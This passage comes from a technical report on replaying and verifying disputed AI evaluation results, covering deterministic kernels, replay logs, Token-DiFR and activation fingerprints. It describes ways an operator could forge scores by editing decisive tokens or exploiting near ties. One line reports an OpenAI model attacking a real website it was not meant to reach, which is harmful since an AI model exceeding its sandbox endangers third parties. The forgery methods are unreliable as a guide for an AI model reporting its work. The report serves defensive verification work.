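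The record should also include output limits and stopping rules. Verma tested Qwen3-8B on 1,319 school mathematics problems, changing only the maximum answer length. The model scored 0.08% with a limit of 8 tokens and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024, because the short limit cut it off before it reached an answer. If the operator doesn't record the limit, a replay could reproduce the start of every answer exactly and still produce a different score.

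The operator should record both the requested settings and the settings the software actually used. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) describes logs that listed a temperature of zero for Anthropic's models, although the requests had omitted the temperature and the models had run at the provider's default. Verma's sample record gives the number format of the KV cache as "auto", so a checker would have to work out which format the program chose.

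### Software, hardware and number formats

Researchers often don't name the inference program they used. Verma cites a 2026 survey of 9,018 papers that used locally run language models. Among those that released no code, only about 36% named the program. In the same survey, one reasoning model's accuracy on school mathematics varied by 16.6 points across five programs, with the same weights, prompts, decoding settings, number format and hardware. Part of the gap came from different default settings and part from rounding.

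The program's name and version don't identify the kernels, which often come from other libraries. The operator should also record the versions of PyTorch, the attention library and CUDA (NVIDIA's software platform for its GPUs), along with any saved autotuning results. A container image, a file that packs a program with its libraries, preserves most of this. The GPU driver is normally outside the container, so the operator should record its version separately.

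The hardware entry should give the exact GPU model, the number of GPUs and how the server divided the AI model among them, since each can change the results.

The record must list the number formats of the weights, the intermediate results and the KV cache separately. Using the wrong format can change the text of most answers, even with greedy decoding. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-3B gave the same text in two formats on 20 of 100 school mathematics problems on an A100 GPU, and on 30 of 100 on an L4.

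### Caches, seeds and grading

If the server's cached and recomputed values are bit-identical, the checker can ignore the cache entry. Otherwise, the operator needs to record how many tokens each request took from the cache, because a note that prefix caching was "on" doesn't show this. Many of the texts could change if the checker starts with an empty cache, as in Verma's caching experiments.

For sampled answers, the record must include each item's seed, the sampling method and any draft model. Without them, the checker would draw different random numbers and could compare only average scores.

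If the record omits the grader, the two parties could agree on all 1,000 transcripts and still disagree about the 62%. The record must include the answer key, the grading code, the rules for failed requests and the formula for the final score. It should also include the raw answer, the extracted answer and the grade for each item. In Khatchadourian's experiments, when the program couldn't find a decision in a model's answer, it filled in the last option on the list. The short logs didn't distinguish these defaults from the model's actual decisions.

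Failed attempts and retries need separate entries so that a later success doesn't hide an earlier failure. *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* (2026) recommends keeping enough evidence from each run to distinguish model failures from equipment failures, and to regrade the outputs without rerunning the model.

Verma cautions that even a complete list of these fields doesn't guarantee an exact match. The list does make known differences visible, so the checker can start with those when a replay fails.

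### Recording the batches instead of changing the kernels

Batch history is the hardest part of the record to get right. Most servers use continuous batching, in which requests join and leave the batch between steps. Verma points out that knowing a server used this policy is not enough to reconstruct the actual batches.

Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that this history is worth recording because, given the history, ordinary inference programs are already deterministic. An operator could use normal kernels and log the batches, and the checker could recreate the same batches.

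To test this, Cankaya ran unmodified vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers on rented NVIDIA GPUs, without turning on any deterministic settings. The models came from the Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM families, in number formats from BF16 down to 4-bit integers. Most prompts were about 10,000 tokens long. Cankaya repeated the runs and compared their token probabilities and, in Transformers, some of the model's internal values.

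The results matched to the last bit when the GPU model, software, number format, batch size and tensor-parallel split stayed the same. Different physical cards of the same GPU model also gave matching results. Updating CUDA from version 12.8 to 12.9 made no difference on an A100, but moving from 11.8 to an early version of CUDA 12 changed internal values by 1 to 5%.

The only exceptions were some models with weights stored as integers, which gave different results on repeated runs. Cankaya traced this to a kernel that uses atomic adds. Qwen3-8B, for example, was deterministic in one compressed format, but in another only with a particular kernel turned on. *BlockLock*'s failure on an H100, where one prompt running alone produced several texts, is another reason for an operator to test the exact set-up instead of assuming it is deterministic.

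For a run without atomic adds, Cankaya lists five things to record:

- the GPU model;
- the exact weights;
- how the server split the model across GPUs, separately for prefill and decode;
- the software versions and any custom kernels;
- the batch size in every forward pass.

The last item is a single number per pass if the server keeps prefill and decode apart. Many servers mix them, and the log then needs more detail. Suppose the disputed request has a 300-token prompt, and two others join it:

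| Pass | Disputed request | Request B | Request C | New tokens in the pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads 300 tokens | – | – | 300 |
| 2 | 1 new token, 300 cached | Reads 500 tokens | – | 501 |
| 3 | 1 new token, 301 cached | 1 new token, 500 cached | – | 2 |
| 4 | 1 new token, 302 cached | 1 new token, 501 cached | Reads 200 tokens | 202 |

Passes 2 and 3 both contain two requests, but one multiplies 501 rows and the other multiplies two rows, so the library may use different kernels for them. A reader could not detect this difference from a log that recorded only the number of requests.

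In Cankaya's experiments, the content of the other requests never affected the result. If that holds for the disputed model, the checker could replace requests B and C with meaningless text of the same lengths, and the operator wouldn't have to reveal other people's conversations. It may not hold for mixture-of-experts models, where the content of the other requests determines how many tokens each expert receives. Three such models gave identical results in Cankaya's tests, but those tests repeated the same runs, so they couldn't reveal whether changing the other requests matters. Storing whole batches would be safer for these models.

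Cankaya's experiments also repeated controlled runs but didn't reconstruct a day of traffic on a busy server. A checker would need software that makes the server follow a recorded schedule to do that, because an ordinary server batches whatever requests are waiting.

### Which route suits an evaluation

To use batch-invariant kernels, the operator has to choose them before the original run, accept any loss of speed and test that they work for the model. The operator can then leave the batches out of the record, and the checker can replay one disputed answer by itself, in a single pass if the results of prefill and decode match exactly.

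Recording the batches doesn't change the original run, but it makes logging and replay harder. A gap in the log could make an honestly reported answer fail to match from that point on. To check one answer that shared its batches with 31 others, the checker may have to process all 32. The checker also has to repeat the decode steps one at a time, because ordinary kernels can give different logits in prefill.

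Cankaya points out that ordinary kernels can help expose an operator who hides requests. Their rounding errors depend on the batch size, so unreported requests in a batch can change the output of the reported ones. With batch-invariant kernels, the output contains no trace of them. Cankaya therefore suggests that an agreement could require kernels that are sensitive to whatever the inspectors need to check. Ordinary kernels can still miss unreported requests, because neighbouring batch sizes sometimes gave the same results, and the batch size stopped affecting prefill for prompts above about 4,000 tokens.

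When a test score is disputed, whether the transcripts are genuine matters more than whether there were hidden requests, so batch-invariant kernels are the better choice where they work. Logging the batches as well would take the operator little effort and would help if the kernels were faulty. An evaluator with a small test and a private server can take the simpler approach of running one request at a time.

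Neither route makes it possible to repeat an old run if the operator used ordinary kernels and kept no batch log. The checker could try likely batch sizes, but the number of possible sequences of batch sizes grows with every token.

### Replay on a different GPU

A replay doesn't always need the same GPU model. Cankaya ran a 1,134-token prompt through Qwen2.5-7B ten times on each of seven NVIDIA GPUs. Two versions of the A100 gave identical results. Two versions of the H100 also gave the same results as each other and as the newer H200, which has more memory but the same type of tensor core. The A100 and the A40 gave different results even though both are from NVIDIA's Ampere generation, so recording only the GPU's generation isn't enough.

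Ordinary kernels generally don't give matching results across GPU generations, and *BlockLock* treats each type of GPU as a separate deployment with its own guarantee. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) fed carefully chosen numbers to the tensor cores to work out how they differ. They found that an A100 adds sixteen products in two groups of eight, while an H100 adds all sixteen together.

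Suppose the first two of sixteen products are 1,000,000 and −1,000,000, the last is 0.01 and the rest are zero. The A100 adds the first eight and gets zero, then adds the last eight and gets 0.01. The H100 aligns all sixteen to the largest and cuts off the digits that don't fit, which removes the 0.01, so its total is zero. No software setting can change the order of addition inside a single tensor-core instruction.

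Cooper and colleagues avoided this difference by not using tensor cores for the matrix multiplications in a model's linear layers, which do most of its arithmetic. Their kernels use simpler instructions whose rounding follows a published standard, and add numbers in an order that depends only on the size of the matrices. They tested three models on four benchmarks, using an A100, an L40S and an H100. With ordinary BF16 kernels, between 31% and 100% of the problems, depending on the model and benchmark, had an answer that differed on at least one pair of GPUs. With the new kernels, only one problem did across all twelve combinations of model and benchmark.

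The logits were less consistent than the texts. Between the A100 and the L40S, the gap between the top two tokens' logits was bit-identical at 98.4% of positions. In comparisons with the H100, it was bit-identical at only 9.6%, because attention and some other operations still used kernels that varied with the hardware. A checker could therefore have compared the texts across all three GPUs, but a stricter comparison of logits would have failed. The largest model had 8 billion parameters. Whether the method works between chips from different makers is still unknown.

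These kernels help only if the operator used them in the original run. A checker can't use them to replay a run that used tensor cores, because the kernels round differently from tensor cores.

### When the original hardware is no longer available

A dispute could arise years after a test, after the operator has replaced its GPUs. The simplest precaution is to keep a few of the original machines, or to know where to rent the same kind. For a large model, that means keeping enough GPUs to split the model the same way as in the original run.

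A checker who doesn't have the type of GPU used in the original run could imitate it in software. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) describes software models of several generations, tested against real chips on millions of random inputs. Badash and colleagues built similar simulators that run on ordinary processors and matched the GPUs on all 100,000 random multiplications of 16 by 16 matrices. The team left attention and complete AI models for future work.

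Cankaya went further and built a program that imitates a complete language model's forward pass on a GPU. It has to copy several sources of rounding:

1. Within the tensor cores, it lines up the products, cuts off the excess bits and adds them just as the chip does.
2. For functions such as exponentials, GPUs use built-in approximations. Cankaya ran the exponential instruction on every possible 32-bit input and saved the answers in a 4-gigabyte table.
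3. To get the order of the larger sums right, the program follows the kernel that NVIDIA's library would choose for each matrix shape, using a catalogue that Cankaya compiled beforehand.
4. It rounds intermediate results to BF16 at the same points as the GPU.

Most tests covered individual parts of Qwen3-4B. For the feed-forward part of a layer, the emulator exactly matched the A100, L40, L40S and H100 when the GPUs used an open NVIDIA library with known kernels. For attention on the A100, it matched all 71 million intermediate values for a 4,000-token text. Cankaya also reports an exact match for a full pass through the model's 36 layers on an A100.

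The emulator's main failure was with NVIDIA's standard library on the H100. At 100 tokens, the emulator got 37.9% of the values in one multiplication wrong because the library selected a proprietary kernel that Cankaya hadn't modelled. The mismatch disappeared at 250 tokens and above. The emulator doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models, although Cankaya examined the code of one and found no kind of arithmetic that the emulator lacked.

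This is good evidence that emulation is possible, but nobody has used an emulator to replay a full evaluation of a leading model. Both the table and the catalogue came from real GPUs, so an inspectorate that expects to rely on an emulator should build and test it while those GPUs are still available.

### Agents and stored tool results

During a run, an agent might search the web, read a file or run a program, and the result becomes part of the model's next prompt. Suppose an agent runs some tests and the output is "3 failed in 0.42 seconds". If the tests take 0.43 seconds in the replay, the model receives a different prompt, and its next answer may change even if every kernel is deterministic.

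The checker can avoid this by replaying the model with stored tool results. The model computes each response again, and the checker compares any tool request in it with the original. If the two match, the checker supplies the stored result instead of running the tool.

*AgentRewind* (2026), a system for restarting agents from an earlier point, shows what such a record can contain. For each model call, it stores the messages, model settings, descriptions of the available tools and the response. For each tool call, it stores the tool's name, the arguments, the result and any error. It also saves the state of the working files before and after each call.

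*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents a system that can run any chosen part of an agent live and take the rest from a record. In full replay, both the model's responses and the tool results come from the record. This tests the code around the model but can't show whether the model wrote the responses. A checker in a dispute would need to run the model live and use the recorded tool results. Chawla and Koul tested their system on six short incidents with simulated model calls, so their results don't show how well it would reproduce a real model's responses.

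A stored tool result is a faithful substitute only if nothing outside the record affects the run. Chawla and Koul give clocks and databases as examples of hidden inputs. If an agent's software adds the time to each prompt, the operator has to store each of those times. When several tools run at once, the operator should also store the order in which their results entered the prompt.

The checker also needs a rule for requests that don't match the record. Chronicle stops if an agent uses a tool more or fewer times than before, but it doesn't detect calls made in a different order. Khatchadourian warns that a fixed list of responses isn't enough if the agent makes different requests. A bit-exact check can use a strict rule, because the first changed request is a mismatch. The checker can note it, return to the recorded history and test the next model call to see whether the problem affects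 one response or many.

Privacy measures can interfere with exact replay. Chronicle removes passwords and personal data before it saves a record. If the model read that information in the original run, the checker no longer has the exact prompt. An evaluator can avoid this by using only invented passwords and names in the test.

Incomplete logs are hard to repair. In Khatchadourian's experiments, the software rewrote the logs of some cases and left the lists of tool outputs empty, so nobody could later check what the agents had seen. An operator should write each log entry once and never replace it.

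### Running the environment again

Replaying the model against stored tool results doesn't show that the results were genuine. If an operator changed "all tests passed" to "3 failed" before the model saw it, the model would respond to the false result, and its response would match on replay. To detect this, the checker has to run the tools again.

Repeating an agent's run requires a copy of the sandbox, the closed environment in which the agent worked, including its files, programs, databases and clock settings. With snapshots like those in AgentRewind, a checker can restore the files as they were before a disputed command and run only that command. Some differences from the original result, such as a changed running time, will not indicate a problem.

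The operator needs to test and record what the sandbox can actually reach over the network, because a record of the intended settings can be wrong. The SC Media commentary describes a test in which OpenAI's model was told that it had no internet access, although the environment could reach the internet. The test used an invented target name that matched a real website, and the model attacked that site.

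Live websites are the hardest part of the environment to check, because a page may change or disappear after the run. A stored copy of the page lets the checker replay the model, but the checker can't confirm that the copy matches what the website showed. An evaluator can avoid the problem by giving agents a fixed local copy of the websites they need.

Running the whole agent again in a restored environment answers the broader question of whether it would behave the same way a second time. Khatchadourian ran Claude Sonnet 4 three times on each of 50 simulated data problems. It made the same decision all three times in 84% of the cases, but used the same tools in the same order in only 26%. In one case, it decided in all three runs to quarantine a trade with a negative price, but called the tool for alerting a human only in the first. These runs used a company's ordinary service, so they show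 how much an agent's actions can vary without controls, but not how a deterministic server would behave.

### Evaluating agents and AI graders

If an inspectorate's AI agent wrote the test prompts, a dispute may involve two models. The checker needs only the prompts and the tested model's replay record to confirm that the tested model gave the recorded answers. Confirming that the agent wrote those prompts requires a second record with the agent's weights, instructions, tools, settings and seeds.

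When an evaluating agent converses with the tested model, each one's output becomes part of the other's input. If the inspectorate stores every message, a checker can replay either side alone, using the stored messages in place of the other model. The developer's state could therefore check, without running the tested model again, whether the evaluating agent followed its recorded instructions. The record must also include messages from any human who corrected or redirected the agent, because those were part of its input too.

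An AI grader needs a similar record. Verma lists the grader's exact version, prompt and decoding settings, plus the order in which the answers were presented if it compared them. Without these, a checker could verify every transcript but couldn't reproduce the grades. Replaying the grader is usually less work than repeating an agent's whole run, because the transcripts already exist.

Outsiders can't repeat a run exactly if the evaluating agent or the grader is available only through a company's interface, because they don't have the model's weights, can't see its batches and can't control its kernels. Fixing the seed isn't enough, as Rinberg and colleagues found with OpenAI's commercial interface. The company may also withdraw the model or change the software behind it before anyone disputes the result.

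An inspectorate that wants other states to be able to challenge its results should therefore use evaluating agents and graders whose weights it holds. If it needs a closed model because no open one is good enough, it should ask the company in advance to preserve that version and agree to replay it. A state challenging the results would then depend on that company for part of the check, which would be hard to accept if the company also built the model under test.

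## Comparing outputs when exact equality fails

A checker may have the right weights and prompts and still fail to reproduce the original output bit for bit. The operator may have replaced its GPUs since the test, used serving software that the checker doesn't have, or kept no record of the batch sizes. The checker then has to decide whether the differences are small enough to have come from rounding.

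Regenerating the answers and checking whether the texts match does not work when replay is not bit-exact. If each token has a 2% chance of differing, independently of the others, only about 0.2% of 300-token answers will match in full, so an honest operator would match on about two answers in a 1,000-item test. In practice, one changed token can also change everything after it.

The checker can feed the recorded answer to the model instead of having it generate a new one. The model then predicts each token from the operator's recorded text, so a difference at token 10 doesn't invalidate the comparison at token 11. The checker can process the whole answer in one prefill pass.

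### Scoring each recorded token

Karvonen and colleagues built a test called Token-DiFR on this idea (the name is short for "token divergence from reference"). It measures how far each recorded token was from being the checker's own choice:

1. Run the model over the prompt and the recorded answer to get the logits at every position.
2. Recreate the sampling noise from the recorded seed and add it to the logits, as in Gumbel-max sampling.
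3. Find the token with the largest sum, t̂. This is the token that the checker would have chosen.
4. Compare its sum with that of the recorded token, t*:

   gap = (ℓ_t̂ + T × g_t̂) − (ℓ_t* + T × g_t*)

   where ℓ is a token's logit, g its noise and T the temperature.
5. Average the gaps over many tokens, and compare the average with a threshold based on honest runs.

In the earlier example, three tokens had logits of 2.0, 1.9 and 0.5, and adding the noise gave 2.10, 2.20 and 0.30. If the operator claims the second token, the gap is zero. If it claims the first, the gap is 0.10, which rounding could explain. If it claims the third, the gap is 1.90, which is much harder to explain.

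If the checker's top-k or top-p filter removes the recorded token, the gap is infinite. The checker caps gaps at a fixed maximum so that a few outliers don't dominate the average.

The seed makes this test strict. Without it, the checker could determine only that the three tokens had probabilities of 47%, 42.5% and 10.5%, so any of them would be plausible. At temperature zero there is no noise, so the checker doesn't need a seed.

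If the operator used random sampling and lost the seeds, the checker can instead use cross-entropy, which measures how improbable the recorded tokens were on average. But an operator can manipulate that average. Karvonen and colleagues ran a compressed model at a slightly lower temperature, which made its tokens about as probable as the original model's. Detection by cross-entropy then fell almost to chance, while Token-DiFR still detected the compressed model.

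### What Token-DiFR can detect

Karvonen and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B in nine configurations each and collected about a million output tokens from each. One configuration was the reference, vLLM on an H200 GPU in BF16. Four were legitimate variations that used A100 GPUs, split the model across four GPUs or ran it in Hugging Face's library. The other four each had one fault: 4-bit weights, an 8-bit KV cache, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, or the wrong seed.

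The overall match rate was more than 98%, but some honest configurations fell below that. The two smaller models matched on about 99% of tokens in every honest configuration. Qwen3-30B-A3B matched on 99.9% when the operator and checker both used the reference set-up, 97% when the operator used an A100, and 95% when the operator used Hugging Face's library.

A high match rate isn't strong evidence by itself. Even with the wrong seed, 76% to 85% of tokens matched, because at most positions one token scores so far above the others that the noise doesn't change which is chosen. The size of the score gaps helps distinguish honest runs from faulty ones, but the checker usually needs many tokens.

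The table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models. Each figure is the probability that a batch of tokens from the faulty set-up scores higher than a batch from an honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

| Tokens in the batch | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit KV cache | Temperature 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.983 | 0.867 | 0.695 | 0.515 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.922 | 0.556 |
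| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.702 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

A single 300-token answer is therefore usually enough to detect 4-bit compression, while detecting the compressed cache takes thousands of tokens. If the honest runs come from a mixture of GPUs, the test doesn't reliably detect the temperature change even with 10,000 tokens. When the checker used the same GPU type, software and split as the operator, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect every fault.

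### Activation fingerprints

A checker can get more information from each token by comparing the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes before the logits. Two runs can choose the same token while their activations differ noticeably. Storing all the activations would take too much space, so the operator saves a compressed version, or fingerprint, during the original run.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) takes the fingerprint from the model's last hidden layer. Every 32 tokens, the operator saves the positions and values of the 128 largest activations, because rounding disturbs large values less than small ones. The operator then encodes these positions and values as the coefficients of a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes, compared with 262 kilobytes for the full activations of 32 tokens in Llama-3.1-8B.

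The checker runs the model over the recorded text, finds the 128 largest activations in its own run and compares them with the stored ones. A floating-point number has an exponent, which sets its scale, and a fraction, which holds its digits. For BF16, the check passes if no more than 38 exponents differ and the fractions of the remaining activations are close enough on average. Ong and colleagues tested the method on three models, varying the GPUs, how the model was split across them and the attention kernels. It detected every change of model, prompt or number format that they tried, with no false positives.

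Karvonen and colleagues found these fixed thresholds too loose to detect small changes such as compression. When they fitted new thresholds to each model, the same fingerprints revealed 4-bit weights within a few tokens. They also designed a fingerprint of their own, Activation-DiFR. Both parties use a shared random matrix P to reduce the thousands of activations for a token, a, to a handful of numbers, and the checker measures the distance

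d = ‖P × a_operator − P × a_checker‖

Random projections of this kind roughly preserve distances, so a large difference in the activations usually stays large after compression. Activation-DiFR could detect 4-bit weights from two tokens and needed 25 to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy.

Neither fingerprint shows that the model wrote the text. Suppose the model answered B and the operator changed the answer to C. The operator can then run the genuine model over the forged transcript and submit a fingerprint of the resulting activations. The fingerprint will match because the checker runs the same model over the same text. Karvonen and colleagues describe such a match as proof of "reconstructability" rather than of authentic generation.

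Fingerprints deter a company that wants to save money by serving a cheaper model, since it would have to run the full model anyway to produce them. Someone forging a test score has no reason to mind that expense. Token-DiFR can catch the forged C because it repeats the sampling step, which shows that the model would have output B.

More elaborate cryptography doesn't remove this limitation. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) has the operator commit to every layer's activations and later open the parts the checker selects, so the checker doesn't have to rerun the model. The paper states that these commitment checks do not establish provenance. They bind the operator to a set of numbers, which it could have computed from an edited text.

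### Setting the threshold

Every approximate test needs a threshold, and the parties to a dispute will disagree about where to set it. Karvonen and colleagues set theirs from honest runs, aiming to flag no more than 1% of honest batches. If a checker applied that standard separately to each of the 1,000 transcripts in the disputed evaluation, it would wrongly flag about ten of an honest operator's transcripts as altered. A higher threshold would reduce false accusations but miss more forgeries.

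The threshold also depends on which set-ups count as honest. In the tests of Qwen3-30B-A3B, legitimate runs in Hugging Face's library had an average gap of 0.06, compared with 0.05 for the 4-bit model (leaving out tokens that failed the filters). Counting those runs as honest makes the 8-bit cache hard to detect, but excluding them may lead the parties to accuse somebody who used a popular, unmodified program. Karvonen and colleagues excluded those runs from their main results, and acknowledge that users must decide which differences are acceptable.

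A high score can also have an innocent cause unrelated to arithmetic. The same researchers sent 2,000 prompts to each of five companies that host Llama-3.1-8B. Three scored higher than a nearly uncompressed model should, judging by the researchers' reference runs. Two of those three were using an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explained much of the difference. An operator can prevent this mistake by recording the exact input tokens, but one reason to use an approximate test is that the record is incomplete.

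Before the evaluation, the parties should agree on the scoring formula, the threshold and the set-ups an honest operator might use, and test these choices on undisputed runs. If they leave this until later, the operator can argue for allowing a wide range of hardware and the challenger for a narrow one, each knowing which choice produces the verdict it wants.

### Changing a few decisive tokens

An operator can raise a score without using a different model. In the example of the disputed 62%, it would need to change 50 wrong answers to right ones. If each transcript has 300 tokens and ends with a single-letter answer, that is 50 tokens out of 300,000.

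An average over the whole run could easily miss the forged letters. Suppose the model strongly preferred its original answers, so that each forged letter has a gap of 10. The forgeries then add 500 to the total but only 0.0017 to the average. Honest vLLM runs of Qwen3-30B-A3B had average gaps from 0.00 to 0.02, depending on the GPU and how the operator split the model. Capping the largest gaps makes the average more stable, but it also makes the forgeries even harder to detect.

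The checker can do better by looking at individual tokens. When the operator and checker both used the reference set-up, about one token in 10,000 had a gap above 0.91. That would be about 30 tokens in the whole test, so 50 forged letters with gaps of 4 or more would stand out. But when the operator used an A100 and the checker an H200, about one token in 1,000 had a gap above 4.02, so about 300 genuine tokens would hide the same forgeries. Many forged letters would fail the checker's filters altogether, but 0.11% of genuine tokens also failed them in that comparison, or about 330 in a test of this size.

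Karvonen and colleagues simulated a rare fault, though not such a targeted forgery. In 1% of cases, the software ignored the logits and picked one of the two leading tokens at random. The ordinary average didn't reveal this fault on Qwen3-30B-A3B. When they set all but the most extreme gaps to zero before averaging, they separated faulty batches of 10,000 tokens perfectly from honest ones. The forged letters would be 60 times rarer than that fault, so the same method might not find them.

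For a multiple-choice test, the checker can use a simpler remedy and score the final letters separately. The 50 forgeries then raise the average over 1,000 letters by 0.5, far above the honest range. This works only if the checker knows which tokens decide the grade, and in an essay or an agent's transcript those tokens could be anywhere.

*MarginGate* (2026) reports that when batching changes a greedy answer in BF16, the change typically occurs where the two highest logits are nearly tied, with no measurable drift in the cached values beforehand. The researchers use this to make decoding repeatable with less computation, by recomputing only the steps with small margins, which were 18.56% of steps on Llama-3.1-8B. The finding also supports examining single tokens in a dispute, because a changed token is suspicious if another token's logit was clearly higher. The experiments covered only greedy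 decoding on dense models.

A dishonest operator can also exploit near ties to select a correct answer. Suppose a 300-token answer has three positions where rounding could have produced either of two tokens. The operator can choose a token at each position, let the model continue normally, and keep a correct answer from the roughly eight versions this produces. Every gap in that version would be small, and three changed tokens in 300 is within the range expected from honest runs. This is similar to retrying wrong answers with new seeds, but fixing the seed in advance doesn't prevent it.

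A checker could look for this by returning to each near tie, choosing the token that ranked highest in its own run and letting the model finish the answer. Some grades will change, and if only rounding caused the differences, about as many should rise as fall. If 60 grades change and 55 of them fall, the operator probably chose the versions that scored higher. But this is again statistical evidence about the whole score, and the checker can't tell from it which of the 55 answers the operator chose deliberately.

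### Tampering inside the model

An operator could also leave the sampling alone and slightly change the activations so that the model produces a different answer. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) tests this attack against AFTUNE, a system in which the operator records the activations at the boundaries between blocks of layers. The checker then recomputes selected blocks inside secure hardware, allowing for rounding error.

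In BF16, the changes needed to alter the output were often as small as ordinary rounding error, so no threshold could separate the two without many false accusations. In FP32, rounding error was three to four orders of magnitude smaller, well below even the smallest successful attack, so the researchers recommend FP32 as the minimum for checking inference. Tampering with the weights was easier to detect because a change useful to an attacker was far larger than rounding error, even in BF16.

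The researchers add that the attack on activations is difficult in practice, because a company answering customers has too little time to calculate the right changes. That time limit doesn't apply to an evaluation run in private, where the operator could spend hours on each answer before submitting the results.

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to settle a dispute over small numerical differences without rerunning the whole model in front of a judge. Before the run, the model's owner publishes commitments to the weights and the sequence of operations, and an error threshold for each operation, measured on several types of GPU. If a challenger's rerun differs by more than the thresholds allow, the parties narrow down the disagreement.

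Suppose the model has 1,000 operations. The operator divides them into ten groups of 100 and commits to the results of each group. The challenger names the first group whose results are outside the threshold, and so accepts all earlier results. The operator then divides the named group into ten, and the process repeats. After three rounds, one operation is left, with inputs that both sides accept.

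A judge can then compare the result of that operation with the worst error that the rules of floating-point arithmetic permit. This check takes little compute and never flags honest rounding as cheating, but its limits are loose. A committee can instead rerun the operation and vote using the measured thresholds, which were 100 to 1,000 times tighter for language models and similar networks. Yao and colleagues tested four models on four types of GPU. Attacks designed to stay within the worst-case limits succeeded up to 2.4% of the time on Qwen3-8B. None succeeded against the measured thresholds, which also produced no false accusations.

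These are the best results for approximate checking in a dispute, but the experiments used FP32. Operators commonly run large models in BF16 or smaller formats, and *Trusting What You Cannot See* found no safe threshold for activations in those formats. The procedure also needs a committee with an honest majority, and rival states may not agree on its members.

### Exact or approximate matching

Yao and colleagues object that exact replay requires giving up chip makers' well-tested libraries, redesigning how kernels add numbers, and restricting hardware that they regard as nondeterministic by design. The first two objections were more persuasive in 2025 than they are now that vLLM, SGLang and DeepSeek have built batch-invariant kernels. The third conflicts with the finding that ordinary kernels usually repeat their results exactly when the batch is the same.

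*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, published in June 2026, argues for exact checks instead. Cankaya argues that statistical checks can limit how much an operator hides in the permitted differences but can't reduce it to zero. An adversary who expects to be caught only for large deviations will keep to small ones. If the operator records the batch sizes and other settings, the replay has no rounding differences that could conceal other changes, and each check simply passes or fails.

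The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Karvonen and colleagues accept that a checker can test for equality when the hardware, software and kernels are fixed, but they expect statistical tests to remain necessary because customers use many hosts with different equipment. They are concerned with checking a commercial service, where the main risk is a fault that affects every answer, which an average over thousands of tokens will reveal. In a disputed evaluation, the fault may be in only 50 chosen answers, but the operator can choose a repeatable set-up before the test begins.

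Exact matching also protects an honest operator better, because a bit-exact replay leaves no differences to explain. If 2% of tokens differ independently, about 998 of the 1,000 transcripts will contain at least one difference, and a hostile state can call any of those a forgery. Even at the 99.9% match rate of the best set-up, about 260 transcripts would contain one. The operator can say that the gaps are small, but it can't prove that it didn't choose among the near ties.

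Approximate matching is still useful when the run is old, the logs are lost or the checker can't obtain the same hardware. It can rule out the wrong model, heavy compression or wholesale rewriting of the transcripts, even when it can't rule out a few careful edits. The checker should first remove as many differences in setup as possible, because the threshold can be tighter when honest runs differ less. In Cankaya's experiments, the number format had the largest effect, followed by the attention software and then the GPU model. The batch size, the GPU split and the choice between prefill and decode mattered less. A checker who lacks only the batch log is therefore in a much better position than one who doesn't know which number format the operator used.

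Where exact replay is possible, it also simplifies fingerprints. Cankaya suggests storing a hash of the last layer's activations at the final token instead of 128 approximate values every 32 tokens. Those activations depend on the preceding computation, so a numerical change anywhere in it will almost certainly change the hash. The checker therefore needs no threshold. An operator could still compute a valid hash from a forged transcript, so the checker must also repeat the sampling.

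## What deterministic execution and replay cost

Exact replay requires the operator to use repeatable kernels, which can slow the original run, and to store a replay record for every test that somebody might later dispute. If somebody does check a result, the checker also needs computing time to run the model again.

### Slowdown in the original run

Thinking Machines published early timings in September 2025. On a server with one GPU, Qwen3-8B produced 1,000 answers of 90 to 110 tokens each. This took 26 seconds with vLLM's ordinary kernels, 55 seconds with a first deterministic version, and 42 seconds after the researchers improved the attention kernel, about 62% longer than with the ordinary kernels. The researchers hadn't tried hard to make the deterministic kernels fast. Their matrix multiplication performed about 20% worse than NVIDIA's cuBLAS, and the gap was larger at very small batch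 sizes.

Gond and colleagues later found a much larger slowdown with the same matrix-multiplication kernels. On one matrix shape from Llama-3.1-8B, cuBLAS peaked at 527 trillion operations per second and the batch-invariant kernel at 194, which is 63% lower. They attribute the gap to the batch-invariant kernel's lack of split-K and of newer GPU features that cuBLAS uses. The slowdown for a single kernel therefore depends heavily on the matrices and the hardware.

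SGLang's first deterministic mode was faster than the Thinking Machines demonstration. LMSYS timed it in September 2025 on batches of 256 requests, using Qwen3-8B on one H200. The table gives the times in seconds, first in ordinary mode and then in deterministic mode.

| Attention library | 1,024 tokens in, 1,024 out | 4,096 in, 4,096 out | 8,192 in, 8,192 out |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashInfer | 31 → 44 (+43%) | 332 → 485 (+46%) | 1,624 → 2,020 (+24%) |
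| FlashAttention-3 | 35 → 44 (+27%) | 380 → 495 (+30%) | 1,438 → 1,953 (+36%) |
| Triton | 37 → 57 (+55%) | 401 → 579 (+45%) | 1,586 → 2,297 (+45%) |

The average slowdown for the first two libraries is 34.35%, the figure LMSYS advertised. A small percentage slowdown can mean that the ordinary mode was already slow. On the longest texts, FlashInfer had the smallest percentage slowdown, but its deterministic run took longer than FlashAttention-3's.

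The slowdown hurts a busy public server more than an evaluator. When Gond and colleagues sent 12 requests per second to SGLang, the median time to complete an answer rose from 2.15 seconds in ordinary mode to 4.64 in deterministic mode. At 18 requests per second, it rose from 2.84 to 10.6 seconds because the slower server fell behind and requests queued. An evaluator who submits all questions at once cares only about total time. In eight workloads of that kind, deterministic mode processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second, so the same work took roughly 30% to 60% longer.

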